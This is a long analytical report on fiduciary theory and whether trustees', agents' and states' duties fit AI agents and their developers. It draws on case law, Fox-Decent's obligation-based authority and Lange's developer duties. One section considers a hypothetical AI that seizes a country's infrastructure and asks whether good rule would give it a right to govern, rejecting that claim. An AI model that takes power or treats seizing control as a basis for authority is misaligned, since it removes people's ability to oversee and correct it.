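# Fiduciary models of authority and obligation for governing AI agents

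## What a fiduciary is, and where AI agents come in

A fiduciary has discretionary power over the affairs of another, called the beneficiary, and must use it on the beneficiary's behalf. Trustees, guardians, lawyers and company directors are familiar examples. The rules that bind them come from equity, the part of English law that the Court of Chancery developed. Lawyers and philosophers have recently begun to ask whether the idea also fits AI agents (AI systems that act with some independence to pursue a goal) and the companies that build them.

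Suppose a retired teacher hands her savings to such an agent. It reads her bank statements, moves money between accounts, trades bonds and files her tax forms, and she checks on it perhaps once a month. This raises the questions of who may direct the agent, whom it must serve and who can stop it. She may presumably direct it, since the money is hers, but the developer that trains and hosts it can change its behaviour overnight for every customer at once. If the developer earns a commission on certain funds, an agent that favours those funds is serving somebody other than her. She can close her account if she notices in time that something is wrong, and the developer can switch the agent off even if she objects.

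The case is harder if the teacher has dementia and her daughter set up the agent, because the person who gives the instructions is then not the person the money is for. Someone who authorises an agent to act and keeps the right to direct it is usually called the "principal". The principal is often also the beneficiary, but here the daughter is the principal and the teacher is the beneficiary.

### The marks of a fiduciary relationship

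Judges have mostly avoided defining a fiduciary in the abstract. They work from a list of recognised relations and, for anything not on the list, from a set of marks. A much-cited set comes from a bitter family dispute, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Frame v. Smith and Smith* (1987). A father sued his former wife for damages because she had moved their three children from Manitoba to Ontario and later to Colorado, changed their surname and diverted his letters and gifts, although he had court orders giving him access. The majority threw the claim out, on the ground that Ontario's family statute already laid down how to enforce such orders. Justice Wilson alone dissented, and the marks come from her dissent. Relationships in which courts have imposed fiduciary duties, she wrote, seem to share three features:

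1. The fiduciary has some power, or some room for discretion.
2. The fiduciary can use it without anyone else's agreement, and its use can change the beneficiary's legal position or practical interests.
3. The beneficiary is especially exposed to whoever holds the power, or at the holder's mercy.

The teacher's agent seems to fit all three, at least if "the fiduciary" can mean whatever holds the power. It chooses among bonds, it trades without asking her, and she is exposed to whatever it does between her monthly visits.

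Wilson's marks also fit relationships that are not fiduciary. An employer has discretionary control over things that matter a great deal to an employee, but Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that employment is not in itself a fiduciary relationship. The Supreme Court of Canada, which had adopted the marks, later called them incomplete. In *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011), about 12,500 residents of long-term care homes, more than half of them 85 or older, alleged that the province had inflated their charges for room and board to cover medical costs it should have paid itself. Although the residents were highly vulnerable, the court struck out the fiduciary claim because their vulnerability did not arise from their relationship with the province and because nothing in the statutes or the alleged facts amounted to an undertaking of loyalty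 to them.

So a claimant who relies on a relation outside the recognised list must show more than vulnerability. The alleged fiduciary must have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the beneficiary's best interests. The claimant must be a defined person, or belong to a defined class, under the fiduciary's control, and must have a legal or substantial practical interest at stake. The undertaking is demanding because the fiduciary must give up everyone else's interests in favour of the beneficiary's in matters affecting that interest.

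Most of the difficulty with the savings agent concerns the undertaking. The software may well display a message promising to put the teacher's interests first, but we can't tell from the marks alone whether that counts as an undertaking by the software, by the developer or by nobody.

### Who appoints, and who benefits

In the recognised fiduciary relations, the undertaking comes with the role, so no one has to prove it case by case. The Supreme Court of Canada lists trustee and beneficiary, executor and beneficiary, solicitor and client, agent and principal, director and corporation, and guardian and ward or parent and child. The recognised relations vary by country; Australian courts, unlike Canadian ones, do not count parents or doctors as fiduciaries. AI agents and their developers are not on the Canadian list, so anyone who wants to hold either to fiduciary duties in Canada has to argue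 from the facts of the relationship or from its likeness to a listed one. This section covers four of the listed relations because they differ in who appoints the fiduciary and who benefits.

In law, an agent is someone who can bind another person, the principal, in contract. The principal appoints the agent, who then works on the principal's behalf. This is the simplest arrangement and the one that "AI agent" brings to mind, though engineers did not choose the word "agent" for its legal meaning.

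A third person, the settlor, normally appoints the trustee, transfers the property and names the people it is for. These beneficiaries may have had no say in the choice of trustee. But a private trust for persons is invalid if nobody can identify its beneficiaries, and it ends if they all die or refuse the benefit.

A court or statute usually appoints a guardian to act for the ward's benefit. Parents are a special case of this arrangement, and their children never agreed to it. Miller and Gold (2015), in *Fiduciary Governance*, describe parental authority as conferred by law for the child's good and not the parents', which is why courts judge parents' actions by the best interests of the child.

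Shareholders ordinarily elect a company's directors, and the directors owe their duty to the corporation. People have long disagreed about whose interests count as the corporation's. Some say only the shareholders' do, while others include those of employees or creditors. Miller and Gold think both sides misdescribe the directors' job, for reasons discussed below.

The appointer and the beneficiary are always the same person only in the first of these arrangements. The arrangements also differ in who can end them. The savings agent could fit any of the first three. If the teacher sets it up for herself, it resembles a legal agent. If she puts money aside for a grandchild and leaves the agent to manage that money, it most resembles a trustee. If a court installs it because she can no longer manage her affairs, it is closer to a guardian. The software might be identical each time, so no one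 can tell from its technical design whom it has to serve.

### What a fiduciary owes

The duty of loyalty requires the fiduciary to serve the beneficiary's interests, not the fiduciary's own or a third party's. Steering the teacher into a fund to earn a hidden commission would breach this duty even if the fund did well.

The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that the role calls for. Selling a bond because of a misread bank statement can breach that duty, even if the mistake was honest.

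The duty to account requires the fiduciary to keep records, report, and justify how it used its power. Without this duty, a beneficiary would have little chance of detecting a breach of the other two.

Lists of fiduciary duties vary. Lange uses four: loyalty, care, good faith and candour, the last of which partly overlaps with accounting. Courts in Delaware, whose company law governs most large American firms, once seemed to treat good faith as a separate duty but now tend to treat it as part of loyalty.

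These standards are all deliberately open-ended, because nobody can write down in advance what an investment adviser should do in every market. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) argues for applying the duties to AI agents for the same reason. A designer cannot specify the right action for every situation an agent might meet, so its instructions are bound to be incomplete, and a legal standard offers a way to interpret them.

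Scholars disagree about where the duties come from. Easterbrook and Fischel, two American scholars of law and economics, treat them as default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Lange leaves the dispute open but reports that courts typically hold fiduciaries to an undertaking even when the contract disavows it, which would matter for any product with terms of service.

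### Serving persons and serving purposes

Miller and Gold's main point is that many fiduciaries, unlike those described so far, do not serve anyone, or not in the same sense. They distinguish service mandates from governance mandates. Under a service mandate, the fiduciary looks after the affairs or property of particular people, who can be identified beforehand and who hold their own rights or powers in relation to the mandate. A lawyer, for example, has no mandate without a client. Under a governance mandate, the fiduciary pursues an abstract purpose, and the whole job can be described without naming a beneficiary.

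Miller and Gold's clearest example of a governance mandate is the charitable trust. A trust that provides dental care for the poor of a city will help many residents if it succeeds, but no individual resident has a right to treatment from it. If a court finds that the founder meant to benefit specific people, the trust fails as a charity. A trust's purpose can outlive everyone involved, but it can also become obsolete, as with a nineteenth-century trust for old horses retired from pulling fire wagons and streetcars, an example they take from a textbook. A court can then substitute a similar purpose.

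A governance mandate is awkward to enforce. If the trustee of a family trust spends its money on a boat for himself, the family can sue. If the trustees of the dental charity do the same, the patients it might have treated ordinarily cannot sue, because the trust owed nothing to any of them individually. Traditionally the state's attorney general can sue instead, and in many American states the donor now can too. The trustees still have duties, but enforcing them depends on an institution with the standing and the staff to do it.

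An AI agent could have either kind of mandate. The teacher's agent serves a person, while an agent that distributes a foundation's research grants "for the advancement of medicine" serves a purpose. A rejected applicant may think the second agent chose badly, but she cannot say that it owed her the money. On Miller and Gold's account, directors may also have governance mandates, which would explain why people have argued for so long about who their true beneficiaries are.

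### Power, authority and obligation

In this report, power is the mere ability to change someone's situation, while authority is a right to decide for others or to bind them. An obligation is something its bearer must do or must not do.

A fiduciary in office differs from others in having both a right to decide for someone and a duty to decide for that person's good. A thief who has the teacher's password, by contrast, has power over her savings but no authority. The school that employed her had power and authority over her working day, but no general duty to run the timetable for her sake. A solicitor whose client has just dismissed him has lost his authority but must still keep the client's secrets.

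According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent derives the state's authority from its obligation to its people. This reverses the more intuitive order, in which someone first grants the right and the duty is added afterwards as a safeguard.

When the teacher's agent sells a bond, it exercises a right to sell in her name, and the sale binds her. People hold a separate right to tell the agent to sell, hold, or stop altogether. The two rights may come from different sources and belong to different relationships. Beneficiaries of a private trust can call the trustee to account, but they ordinarily cannot tell the trustee which shares to buy. A ward may have no power to instruct the guardian at all. The teacher's signature might give the agent every right it needs to trade for her without settling whether the developer may retrain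 it next month in a way that costs her money.

What gives an AI agent the right to decide for people is a separate question from what gives people the right to direct the agent, and answering one may not help answer the other. For instance, if a system may decide for people because it serves them well, that does not settle who may correct it when it serves them badly.

### Three candidates for the role

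Writers who apply fiduciary ideas to AI have identified different fiduciaries. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, the fiduciary is an AI agent working for the person who deploys it. For Lange, it is the developer, at least where users come to rely on a hosted assistant over weeks or months. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers AI systems that would govern within limits, a case that is still hypothetical.

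| Candidate for fiduciary | Power it would hold | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system with public powers | To make decisions that bind a population | The people subject to those decisions |
| An AI agent serving a user | To act for the user, for example with money, data or contracts | The user, or the person for whom the user set it up |
| The developer | To shape and revise the system's behaviour, its memory and the way it engages users | The users who rely on the system |

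More than one candidate could be a fiduciary at the same time. In principle, the teacher's agent and its developer could both owe her loyalty, much as a solicitor and the solicitor's firm can both owe duties to one client.

The beneficiary of a public system looks like the least secure entry. In *Alberta*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that "no fiduciary duty is owed to the public as a whole". A government has to spread limited resources among groups with equally valid claims, while a fiduciary has to put one side's interests above all others, and the judges saw no general way to do both. The only duty to a group as such that they could identify was the Crown's duty to Aboriginal peoples over lands it holds in trust for them. Miller and Gold propose that if the state has a governance mandate, it can be a fiduciary for public purposes without anyone having to specify its beneficiaries.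 An AI system with public powers might fit the same description, but then, as with the dental charity, somebody other than the people it affects may have to hold the right to complain.

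## The view that authority rests on obligation rather than consent

Governments decide for people who never appointed them. Philosophers in the social contract tradition try to justify this by finding some sense in which the people agreed. Fox-Decent (2012), in *Sovereignty's Promise*, turns from agreement to fiduciary law. He argues that the state is a fiduciary of its people, and that the duty it owes them gives it the authority to announce and enforce law. If he is right, an AI system with public powers might not need anyone's agreement either, so it matters exactly how a duty could produce a right to rule.

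### The argument step by step

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. States claim authority over a great many people who never agreed to it.
2. Parents, guardians and agents of necessity rightly hold power over people who never agreed to it either.
3. They hold it rightly only if they use it on those people's behalf.
4. The state holds power over its people that they cannot resist.
5. So the state owes them a fiduciary duty, namely to secure their equal freedom under law.
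6. With that duty comes the authority to make and enforce law, within the limits that the duty sets.

According to consent theory, authority is legitimate only if those subject to it have agreed to it. In *The Private Law State*, Davis (2018) quotes Fox-Decent's main objection, that "few individuals have ever explicitly consented to anything like the vast authority states claim". Someone who takes an oath of citizenship may have consented, but someone born in Toronto probably hasn't. Some consent theorists answer that people agree tacitly by staying in the country and using its roads and courts. This is weak evidence of agreement when the alternative is to leave one's family, job and language for a country whose government will claim the same authority.

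Parents may decide where a child sleeps and which medicine she takes, although the child didn't choose them. A guardian may decide for a ward who cannot understand the question. A less familiar case is the agent of necessity. In the usual example, a ship's master cannot reach the owners of the fruit he is carrying, which has begun to rot. He may sell it for them without their permission, and the sale binds them. The owners are competent adults who are only out of reach, so the example is more useful than parents or guardians for a theory about citizens. Fox-Decent calls the state a "public agent of necessity".

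Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, rely on two principles to explain why such power is rightful only if the holder uses it for the other person. The first, from Kant, forbids using people as mere means. The second is non-domination, the idea that a person is unfree if she is subject to somebody's unchecked power to interfere with her, even if he never uses it. A guardian who could sell his ward's house and keep the money dominates her even if he is too decent to do it. Fiduciary law checks his power by requiring him to act for her and to be ready to explain how his decisions are meant to benefit her.

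The state can tax people, imprison them and take their land for a railway, and they have no effective way to refuse. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) argue in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* that the state's "institutional assumption of irresistible sovereign powers" gives it a duty to provide equal security under the rule of law. The state owes this duty to everyone subject to its power, including foreigners. On their view, human rights are the claims that people hold against the state because of this duty, not timeless natural rights.

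The necessity is less obvious in the state's case, because citizens, unlike the owners of the fruit, can be reached. Suppose two neighbours disagree about the boundary between their gardens. They have equal standing, so neither may dictate the answer, and neither should judge her own case. Criddle and Fox-Decent take this ban on dictating terms from Hobbes, and Davis identifies it as the starting point of their theory. The neighbours need a third party to settle the matter, even if both are brilliant lawyers. By settling such disputes, the state does something for people that they cannot rightly do for themselves.

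The argument from duty to authority seems to be that nobody can secure people's freedom against one another without announcing and enforcing rules, so whoever has the duty to secure that freedom must also have the right to announce and enforce them. The duty also limits the right. A state would have no authority to enslave some of its people, because doing so could not secure their freedom.

Fox-Decent discusses Canadian decisions about the Crown's duties to Aboriginal peoples to show that a state can be a fiduciary. The decisions do show this, but the Supreme Court of Canada treated those duties as an exception in *Alberta*, so the decisions give little support to the claim that the state owes a fiduciary duty to everybody.

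### Acting on everyone's behalf

Criddle and Fox-Decent turn the theory into a test of legitimacy. A state's actions are legitimate only if they can be interpreted as done "in the name of or on behalf of" each person under its power, including those who lose by a decision. A shopkeeper may resent a new tax and have voted against it, but the government can explain to her what the tax pays for and why she should bear a share. It could not offer a comparable justification to a man it is torturing.

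For this reason they treat the bans on torture, genocide, apartheid and arbitrary killing as absolute, and compare them to the strict rule against self-dealing by trustees. Most other rights allow exceptions. A court typically asks whether the state has infringed the right and, if it has, requires the state to show that the infringement is a proportionate means to a public end.

The test concerns the reasons officials can give in public, not their private motives, although two critics, Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob, think fiduciary loyalty does depend on motive. A careless decision still fails the test if it happens to turn out well. Criddle and Fox-Decent cite *Agiza v. Sweden*, in which the UN Committee Against Torture took the view that a state can breach its obligations by deporting someone in reckless disregard of a serious risk of torture, even if the person is not tortured afterwards.

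The weakness of testing whether rule can be interpreted as service is that almost any ruler can describe his rule that way. Davis recalls that European colonial powers called themselves guardians of the peoples they colonised. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, used fiduciary ideas to conclude both that Indigenous peoples had natural rights to their lands and that Spain was justified in taking them. Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that rulers can't judge their own conduct. Officials must disclose their reasons and let an independent body examine them. That is a good answer, but it leaves the test with little force where no such body exists.

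### What a consent theorist can say

Consent theory is strongest when its defenders stop trying to show that existing states are legitimate. On this strict version, a government has no authority over an adult who has not agreed to obey it, however much good it does. She does not owe it obedience as such, but she still has other reasons to do some of what the law requires. She shouldn't assault people, which was wrong before any legislature forbade it, and she has an excellent reason to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else.

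A strict consent theorist can therefore accept that hardly anyone has consented and conclude that hardly any government is legitimate. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff went further, claiming that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy (Gur 2024, *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*). Many people will find these conclusions hard to believe, but their disbelief doesn't show that the reasoning is mistaken.

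The authority of parents and guardians is a weak objection to the strict view that authority requires consent. Consent matters where someone can give or refuse it, and a small child can't. Her parents also lose their authority as she grows up. Comparing competent adults with children looks paternalistic, and Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues list this among the objections to theories like theirs in *Fiduciary Government* (2018).

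The comparison is also legally doubtful, in Australia and elsewhere. Davis cites a Connecticut appeal court that held that the parent-child relationship is not fiduciary in itself. Scholars who think of fiduciary duties as contract terms would trace all fiduciary relationships to consent. Davis concludes that private fiduciary law is too divided to settle whether a state's authority can rest on anything other than consent.

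The example of the ship's master is harder to dismiss, because the cargo's owners are competent. But his authority is narrow, because he may sell the cargo only when he cannot reach the owners, and he must follow their instructions once he can. A government can consult its citizens at any time, and democracies do so every few years in elections. A consent theorist could therefore accept that emergencies create authority but deny that they justify a government's lasting authority.

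The case of the two neighbours is probably the best answer to this. A ship's master who reaches the owners gets one instruction, but an official who asks the neighbours where the boundary runs gets two conflicting ones. They needed a judge because they disagreed, so they still need one even when they can be consulted.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that people need some public authority, not why that authority should belong to this government rather than a rival that would judge equally well. Consent would show why, in the rare cases where people have given it, because an agreement is made with a particular party.

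### Raz and the right to command

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also tried to explain authority without consent. Under his "service conception", authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The central condition, as Fox-Decent (2014) states it in *Fiduciary Authority and the Service Conception*, is that a person would probably follow reason better by treating the authority's directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement. Suppose a food agency limits the mercury in fish. Shoppers have good reason to avoid mercury poisoning but no means of testing the fish, so they do better by sticking to the agency's limit than by guessing.

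In *The Service Conception*, Kirby lists two further conditions, which he calls dependence and independence. Dependence means that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Independence means that getting the right answer on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. An agency that was very good at choosing husbands might fail this condition. Kirby also asks whether Raz silently assumes a fourth condition, that people must reliably believe the authority meets the other three.

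Authority of this kind can vary by person and by subject. A toxicologist who knows more about mercury than the agency does might have no reason to defer to it on mercury in fish, though she should still defer to it on food colouring. Raz accepts this consequence, and Roughan (2025), in *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority*, reports that on his view there is no general obligation to obey the law. For Fox-Decent, by contrast, the state owes the same duty to everyone under its power, which would seem to give it the same authority over the toxicologist as over anyone else.

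Critics say Raz has explained when it is wise to defer to someone, but not when that person has a right to command. Suppose the retired teacher from the previous section lives next door to a former fund manager, and would do better by following all his instructions about her savings. She would be sensible to ask him for advice, but he would have no right to order her to sell a bond and no grounds for complaint if she ignored him.

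Stephen Darwall raised an objection of this sort and proposed a "second-personal" conception instead, on which authority belongs to the relation between someone who makes a demand and someone who is accountable for meeting it. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, disagree with both Darwall and Raz about where to start, and prefer a simpler idea of authority as just normative authority over action. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that the problem includes the standing to make demands, which he had assumed his account covered. Many readers found the account too thin, and he modified parts of it while defending the rest.

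Fox-Decent takes the objection seriously and tries to repair Raz's theory by putting it inside a fiduciary relationship. Whoever holds the power to give directives has a fiduciary duty to give only those that respect the reasons for which she has that power. He thinks this duty explains her authority because it ties her use of the power to the grounds on which she holds it. The food agency owes such a duty to shoppers, but the fund manager next door owes no such duty to the teacher, which would explain why he can only advise her.

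But the explanation begins with someone who already has, for good reasons, a power to give directives. The duty governs how she uses that power, so the power must come from something else. If the neighbour promised to look after the teacher's savings in her interests alone, he might owe her loyalty. He still could not order her to sell the bond unless she, a court, or somebody else entitled to do so gave him the right.

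### A duty without an office

Private law offers a sharper example of the same point. Suppose a flat is held in trust for two children and the only trustee dies. An uncle whom nobody has appointed starts collecting the rent and using it to pay their school fees. English lawyers call such a person a *trustee de son tort*, law French for a trustee "of his own wrong". Because he has meddled in the trust, the courts hold him to a trustee's duties. He must account for the rent, make good any losses he causes and give up any profit he has made.

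An uncle who manages a flat held in trust without being appointed trustee takes on the obligations of the office but has no right to hold it. He must hand over the keys when a properly appointed trustee asks for them, however well he has managed the flat. If such obligations produced authority, people could make themselves trustees by meddling in a trust.

Miller, writing later without Gold, describes fiduciary law as having two layers. The first consists of rules that define relationships such as trusteeship and give powers to the people in them. The second, which lies over the first, consists of general principles of equity that impose duties. On this account, the uncle is subject to the duties, but no rule has given him a trustee's powers.

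A defender of Fox-Decent could say that the uncle's case is special because a court can always decide who the real trustee is, while no higher body can do this for a sovereign state, at least not in the same way. However, Fox-Decent and Criddle have themselves come to rely on something similar. On Davis's reading of their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, international law sets criteria for recognising states, and recognition turns a state's raw power into legal authority, so the law itself entrusts the state with its authority.

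This supplies the missing rule that confers power, but it changes the theory. Authority now comes from the act of entrusting, and the duty is the condition attached to it. Davis adds that the raw power might have come from popular consent, conquest or a claim of divine right, but on this account the state's legal authority still derives from recognition.

According to *Fiduciary Principles and the State* (2019), a fiduciary view of state authority need not be a complete theory of political legitimacy. One could hold, more modestly, that no one has public authority without owing a fiduciary duty, that the duty determines how far the authority extends, and that the source of the authority is a separate question. This seems easier to defend than the claim that the duty creates the authority, which conflicts with the private law from which the theory starts. The uncle is a fairly ordinary example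 of that conflict.

### If an AI system simply took power

Suppose a very capable AI system gained control of a country's payments, electricity and communications. Nobody appointed it, and nobody could remove it. If it ran everything well and treated people fairly, would it have a right to rule?

A consent theorist would say that an AI system has no right to rule, or at most a right to rule those who have agreed. On Raz's theory, the system seems to have authority over people if they comply better with their reasons by following its directives, at least on matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Fox-Decent's argument, read literally, gives the system the strongest claim. Because the system has power that people cannot resist, it owes them a duty to secure their equal freedom, and with that duty comes authority to make law. This result would be alarming,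 because a system's claim to rule would be clearer the more completely it had seized power.

The best reply is that the uncle has the duty but not the authority. He must look after the flat while he has the keys, but he must also give them up to the rightful trustee. By the same reasoning, the system would have to keep the hospitals supplied while it controlled the electricity, and return control to the government it had displaced. Good management in the meantime would reduce what it had to answer for, but would not make it the rightful ruler.

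The idea of necessity supports this reply. A ship's master may sell the fruit because nobody with a better claim can act in time, but in a country with working courts and a legislature, those institutions can act. A system that had pushed them aside could not fairly plead an emergency it had created. A concern about domination also supports the reply. Criddle and Fox-Decent rest the fiduciary condition partly on the idea that unchecked power makes people unfree even in good hands, and they want independent reviewers to test a ruler's reasons. If the system could ignore an independent court's judgment against it, however damning, people would be as much at its mercy as before.

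The reply works well when there is a rightful government to give the power back to. But if the government had collapsed and only the system could keep the water clean, the argument from necessity would apply to the system much as it would to an army engineer after an earthquake. The system would presumably have some authority to ration fuel and close roads until people could set up something better. This seems acceptable because the authority is narrow and would end with the emergency.

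Recognition is a more awkward case, because states recognise many others that began in conquest. If the world's governments recognised the AI system as the lawful ruler of the territory it had taken, the version of the theory in which law entrusts the ruler with power might well give it authority. Fox-Decent could insist that recognition counts only if the ruler acts on behalf of everyone and submits to review. That would exclude the system as described. It would also make the system's right to rule depend on a decision by human institutions, which is closer to an appointment than to a right based on power and duty alone.

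None of this settles who would be entitled to direct the system. John Locke described legislative power as fiduciary and thought that the people could take it back from a legislature that betrayed its trust, but a right to take power back differs from a right to direct its day-to-day use.

### A fiduciary with millions of beneficiaries

A validly appointed public fiduciary still has to serve a whole population. Davis, in *The false promise of fiduciary government* (2014), argues that politicians and officials, unlike private fiduciaries, do not serve a discrete class of beneficiaries with discernible interests. A member of Congress might be a fiduciary for those who voted for her, for everyone in her district or for the American people. Fiduciary law doesn't settle which, and any choice needs a contestable political theory to justify it. Davis finds that American federal lawmakers have adopted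 a few narrow fiduciary rules for officials, against corruption and blatant self-dealing, and he thinks these lend the wider theory little support.

In his later article, Davis describes a trade-off: actual rules that courts borrow from private law fit public life badly, while general ideas such as loyalty fit better but no longer decide cases. He discusses a proposal about legislators who redraw the districts in which they will stand for election, a conflict of interest rather like that of a company director who does a deal with his own company. Courts would examine the new districts strictly unless the legislators had left the job to a disinterested commission, since company law lets directors avoid strict review in a similar way. Davis doubts that an electoral commission would work like a group of disinterested reviewers in a company. He also doubts that a duty keeps its meaning once courts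 separate it from the remedies and procedural rules it developed alongside.

Jackson, in *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (2024), worries about how judges would apply such duties to legislators. In private law, she says, principals and settlors are the source of the fiduciary's authority and can give clear guidance, and the beneficiaries' interests are relatively easy to determine. Legislators often have neither. Members of Congress who vote themselves a pay rise look disloyal, but they may believe that better-paid legislators take fewer bribes. A judge who strikes down the rise is in effect making policy. Jackson also fears that talking as though the people had a single will makes it easier for demagogues to claim that they alone know what the people want.

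If public duties are to be modelled on any part of fiduciary law, Jackson would choose company law. Directors, like officials, act for a large and indefinite group whose members disagree. Under the "business judgment rule", courts mostly leave directors' honest and informed decisions alone. They protect shareholders' rights to vote and to see the company's records, but intervene in the substance of a decision only in cases such as waste or unjustified self-dealing. Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote against the directors at the next election. Jackson similarly wants citizens to control officials more through politics than through lawsuits, though she recognises that political rights, unlike shareholders' rights, are universal.

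Davis reports that, on the usual American view, corporate directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders and not to everyone the company affects. A state modeled on this might owe fiduciary duties to its citizens but not to refugees at its border, whom Criddle and Fox-Decent want to include.

Defenders of the theory hold that a fiduciary can have more than one loyalty. Lawyers must fight for their clients but may not mislead the court. In a chapter of *Fiduciary Government*, Criddle and Fox-Decent describe such professionals as having a "first-order" commission from a client and a "second-order" commission to serve certain public purposes, which limits what they may do for the client. They argue that legislators similarly serve their constituents within limits set by a duty to the whole nation. Legislators owe everyone fair and reasonable regard for their interests, because undivided loyalty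 to each person would be impossible.

Other replies concern what it means to act for the public. In *Fiduciary Administration*, Criddle (2010) argues that government agencies represent people by deliberating and acting reasonably for the public welfare, not by obeying a changeable public will. Miller adds in *Fiduciary Government* that a people can exist as a single legal person because someone represents it. If that is right, critics should not expect the beneficiary to exist before anyone starts to govern. Miller and Gold's governance mandate would avoid the difficulty differently, because it needs no particular beneficiaries.

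These replies show that someone can be a fiduciary for people whose interests conflict. But "fair and reasonable regard" sounds much like what constitutional and administrative law already require, and Davis had complained that modest versions of the theory only restate old problems of public law. Fairness between groups also differs from loyalty. Theodore Rave, in another chapter of *Fiduciary Government*, distinguishes an agent who cheats his principal from a majority that exploits a minority. He points out that rules against self-interest are designed to stop the cheating agent and do much less to protect the minority.

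An AI system with public powers might easily follow the rules against self-dealing, because it might have no personal wealth or relatives to benefit. It would still have to decide, for example, which of two valleys to flood for a reservoir. The people in both valleys are its beneficiaries, so a duty of loyalty doesn't determine whose houses to flood. On Jackson's model, they could at least try to vote the system out afterwards, if it held an office from which voters could remove it.

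## The view that the duties fall on the company behind the agent

If the retired teacher's savings agent costs her money, suing the software would be pointless because it owns nothing. The developer has assets and decided how the agent would behave. Lange treats the developer as the fiduciary. He thinks writers on AI have focused too much on how the agent treats the user and too little on the company that can revise the agent at any time.

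### From control to an undertaking

Lange starts with the developer's continuing discretion. Long after a user signs up, the developer can change the assistant's persona, what it remembers and at what point it steps in if the user seems to be in trouble. These choices affect the user's time, mental health and decision-making.

The user is also vulnerable to the developer. She has no access to the training data or the developer's tests, so she can't check for herself whether the system works in her interests. She can adjust her settings, keep some things private or leave, but none of this protects her from a change the developer makes for reasons unrelated to her welfare.

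The teacher relies on her agent more as she uses it. After a year, it has stored details of her bills, habits and worries about money, and she would have to start again if she switched to a rival.

Lange does not think this discretion is enough by itself to make developers fiduciaries, since employers have it too. Developers are also not fiduciaries by status, as trustees are, so he has to show from the facts of the relationship that the developer has given an undertaking and that the user reasonably relies on it.

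Lange thinks developers give this undertaking through the design of the product. An assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself in every conversation as attentive, constant and concerned for the user, which invites her to rely on it. The undertaking is stronger if the system is built for sensitive advice or emotional support, draws out a lot of personal information, and is meant for long-term use. Any developer that crosses the threshold owes all the duties, though they are more demanding for a companion app than for a productivity tool. Lange sets the threshold fairly low, so the developer of a general-purpose assistant would cross it with a user who has used the assistant for months with her own custom instructions.

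The argument is probably weakest where it infers an undertaking from the system's design. A warm manner is not obviously an undertaking of loyalty in the Supreme Court of Canada's demanding sense. A good salesman is attentive and remembers his customers' names, but they still know that he works for the shop. The savings agent is a better case, mainly because the developer offers it as something that will look after her money. The purpose for which the company built the system seems to matter much more than how friendly it is.

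Lange can partly avoid this difficulty because he mostly describes how companies ought to organise themselves, not what a court would award. A developer might owe its users loyalty even if a judge would dismiss their claim.

When one company trains a model and another hosts it, Lange assigns each duty to the company that controls the relevant work. Whoever sets the training goals owes loyalty in setting them, and whoever monitors and revises the system owes care and good faith. He leaves aside models that people download and run on their own machines.

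### The four duties at work

Lange gives each duty a risk to the user and several measures to reduce it. The table lists one measure for each.

| Duty | Risk to the user | A measure the developer should take |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The assistant steers her towards staying engaged, whatever her own interests | Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design how the assistant treats users |
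| Care | Harm builds up too slowly for her to notice | Monitor conversations in aggregate for gradual harm |
| Candour | The assistant suggests a relationship that the developer will not sustain, or it changes without warning | Announce important changes in advance |
| Good faith | The developer remakes the assistant on grounds she never authorised | Review major revisions internally and record the reasons |

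The duty of care includes a duty to find out whether the assistant is harming its users. Someone prone to delusions may lose touch with reality over several weeks of talking to an assistant that confirms whatever he believes. Each reply may look harmless to him, but the developer can see the pattern across many users. On Lange's view, a developer that could look for such patterns and doesn't is in breach even if it could not have prevented the harm. He admits that this requires the developer to monitor its users more closely, which gives it more power over them.

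Lange's best evidence for the duty of candour comes from Replika, a companion app. After an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a user forum rose roughly fivefold. A warning would have given users time to decide whether to stay, though it would not have prevented the change.

Good faith is the most unusual of the four duties. Lange imagines a developer that decides its users would be better off with an assistant that pushes back more often. It expects engagement to fall, but it announces the change, explains why and makes it. The developer hides nothing, gains nothing and ignores no known harm. Lange still thinks it wrongs people who had set up their assistants differently, because signing up did not authorise the developer to decide what is good for them. He compares it to a trustee who invests competently but chooses investments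 according to her ideology. A developer may still revise the system to obey the law or prevent abuse, as long as that is its real reason.

### Disloyalty without harm

Suppose the savings agent's developer earns money from advertisements in its app, so it earns more the longer the teacher stays. The developer tests two versions of the agent. The first answers her question about a bond, and she leaves after two minutes. The second gives the same answer, then mentions a possible problem with a different bond, and she stays for ten minutes. The developer releases the second version because she stays longer. The warning turns out to be useful, and she ends the year slightly richer.

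On Lange's view, the developer has breached its duty of loyalty even if the result is good, because the breach lies in the basis for its choice. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests trust money in a successful venture from which she personally profits.

This strictness makes sense for someone in the teacher's position. She never sees the version that would have let her go after two minutes, so if she had to prove harm, she could hardly ever enforce the duty. But Lange also says that loyalty allows developers to have commercial interests, so long as those interests do not subordinate the user's. These two views are hard to reconcile without some further limit, because every company with paying customers wants them to stay, and if that wish alone were a breach, no commercial developer could be loyal.

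Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement that a developer can use to train an assistant. The first tracks whether users actually benefit, as loyalty requires. The second is satisfaction ratings, which are an imperfect guide to people's interests, so relying on them is initially a question of competence. The third is engagement figures tied to retention or revenue, which create a real conflict because they bring the developer's own interest into the decisions that shape the assistant. The breach therefore seems to begin only when the wish to keep customers starts to influence the design.

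Lange takes his order of remedies from fiduciary law. The fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by stopping the conflicting interest from affecting its judgement. If that fails too, it must stop the conflicted activity.

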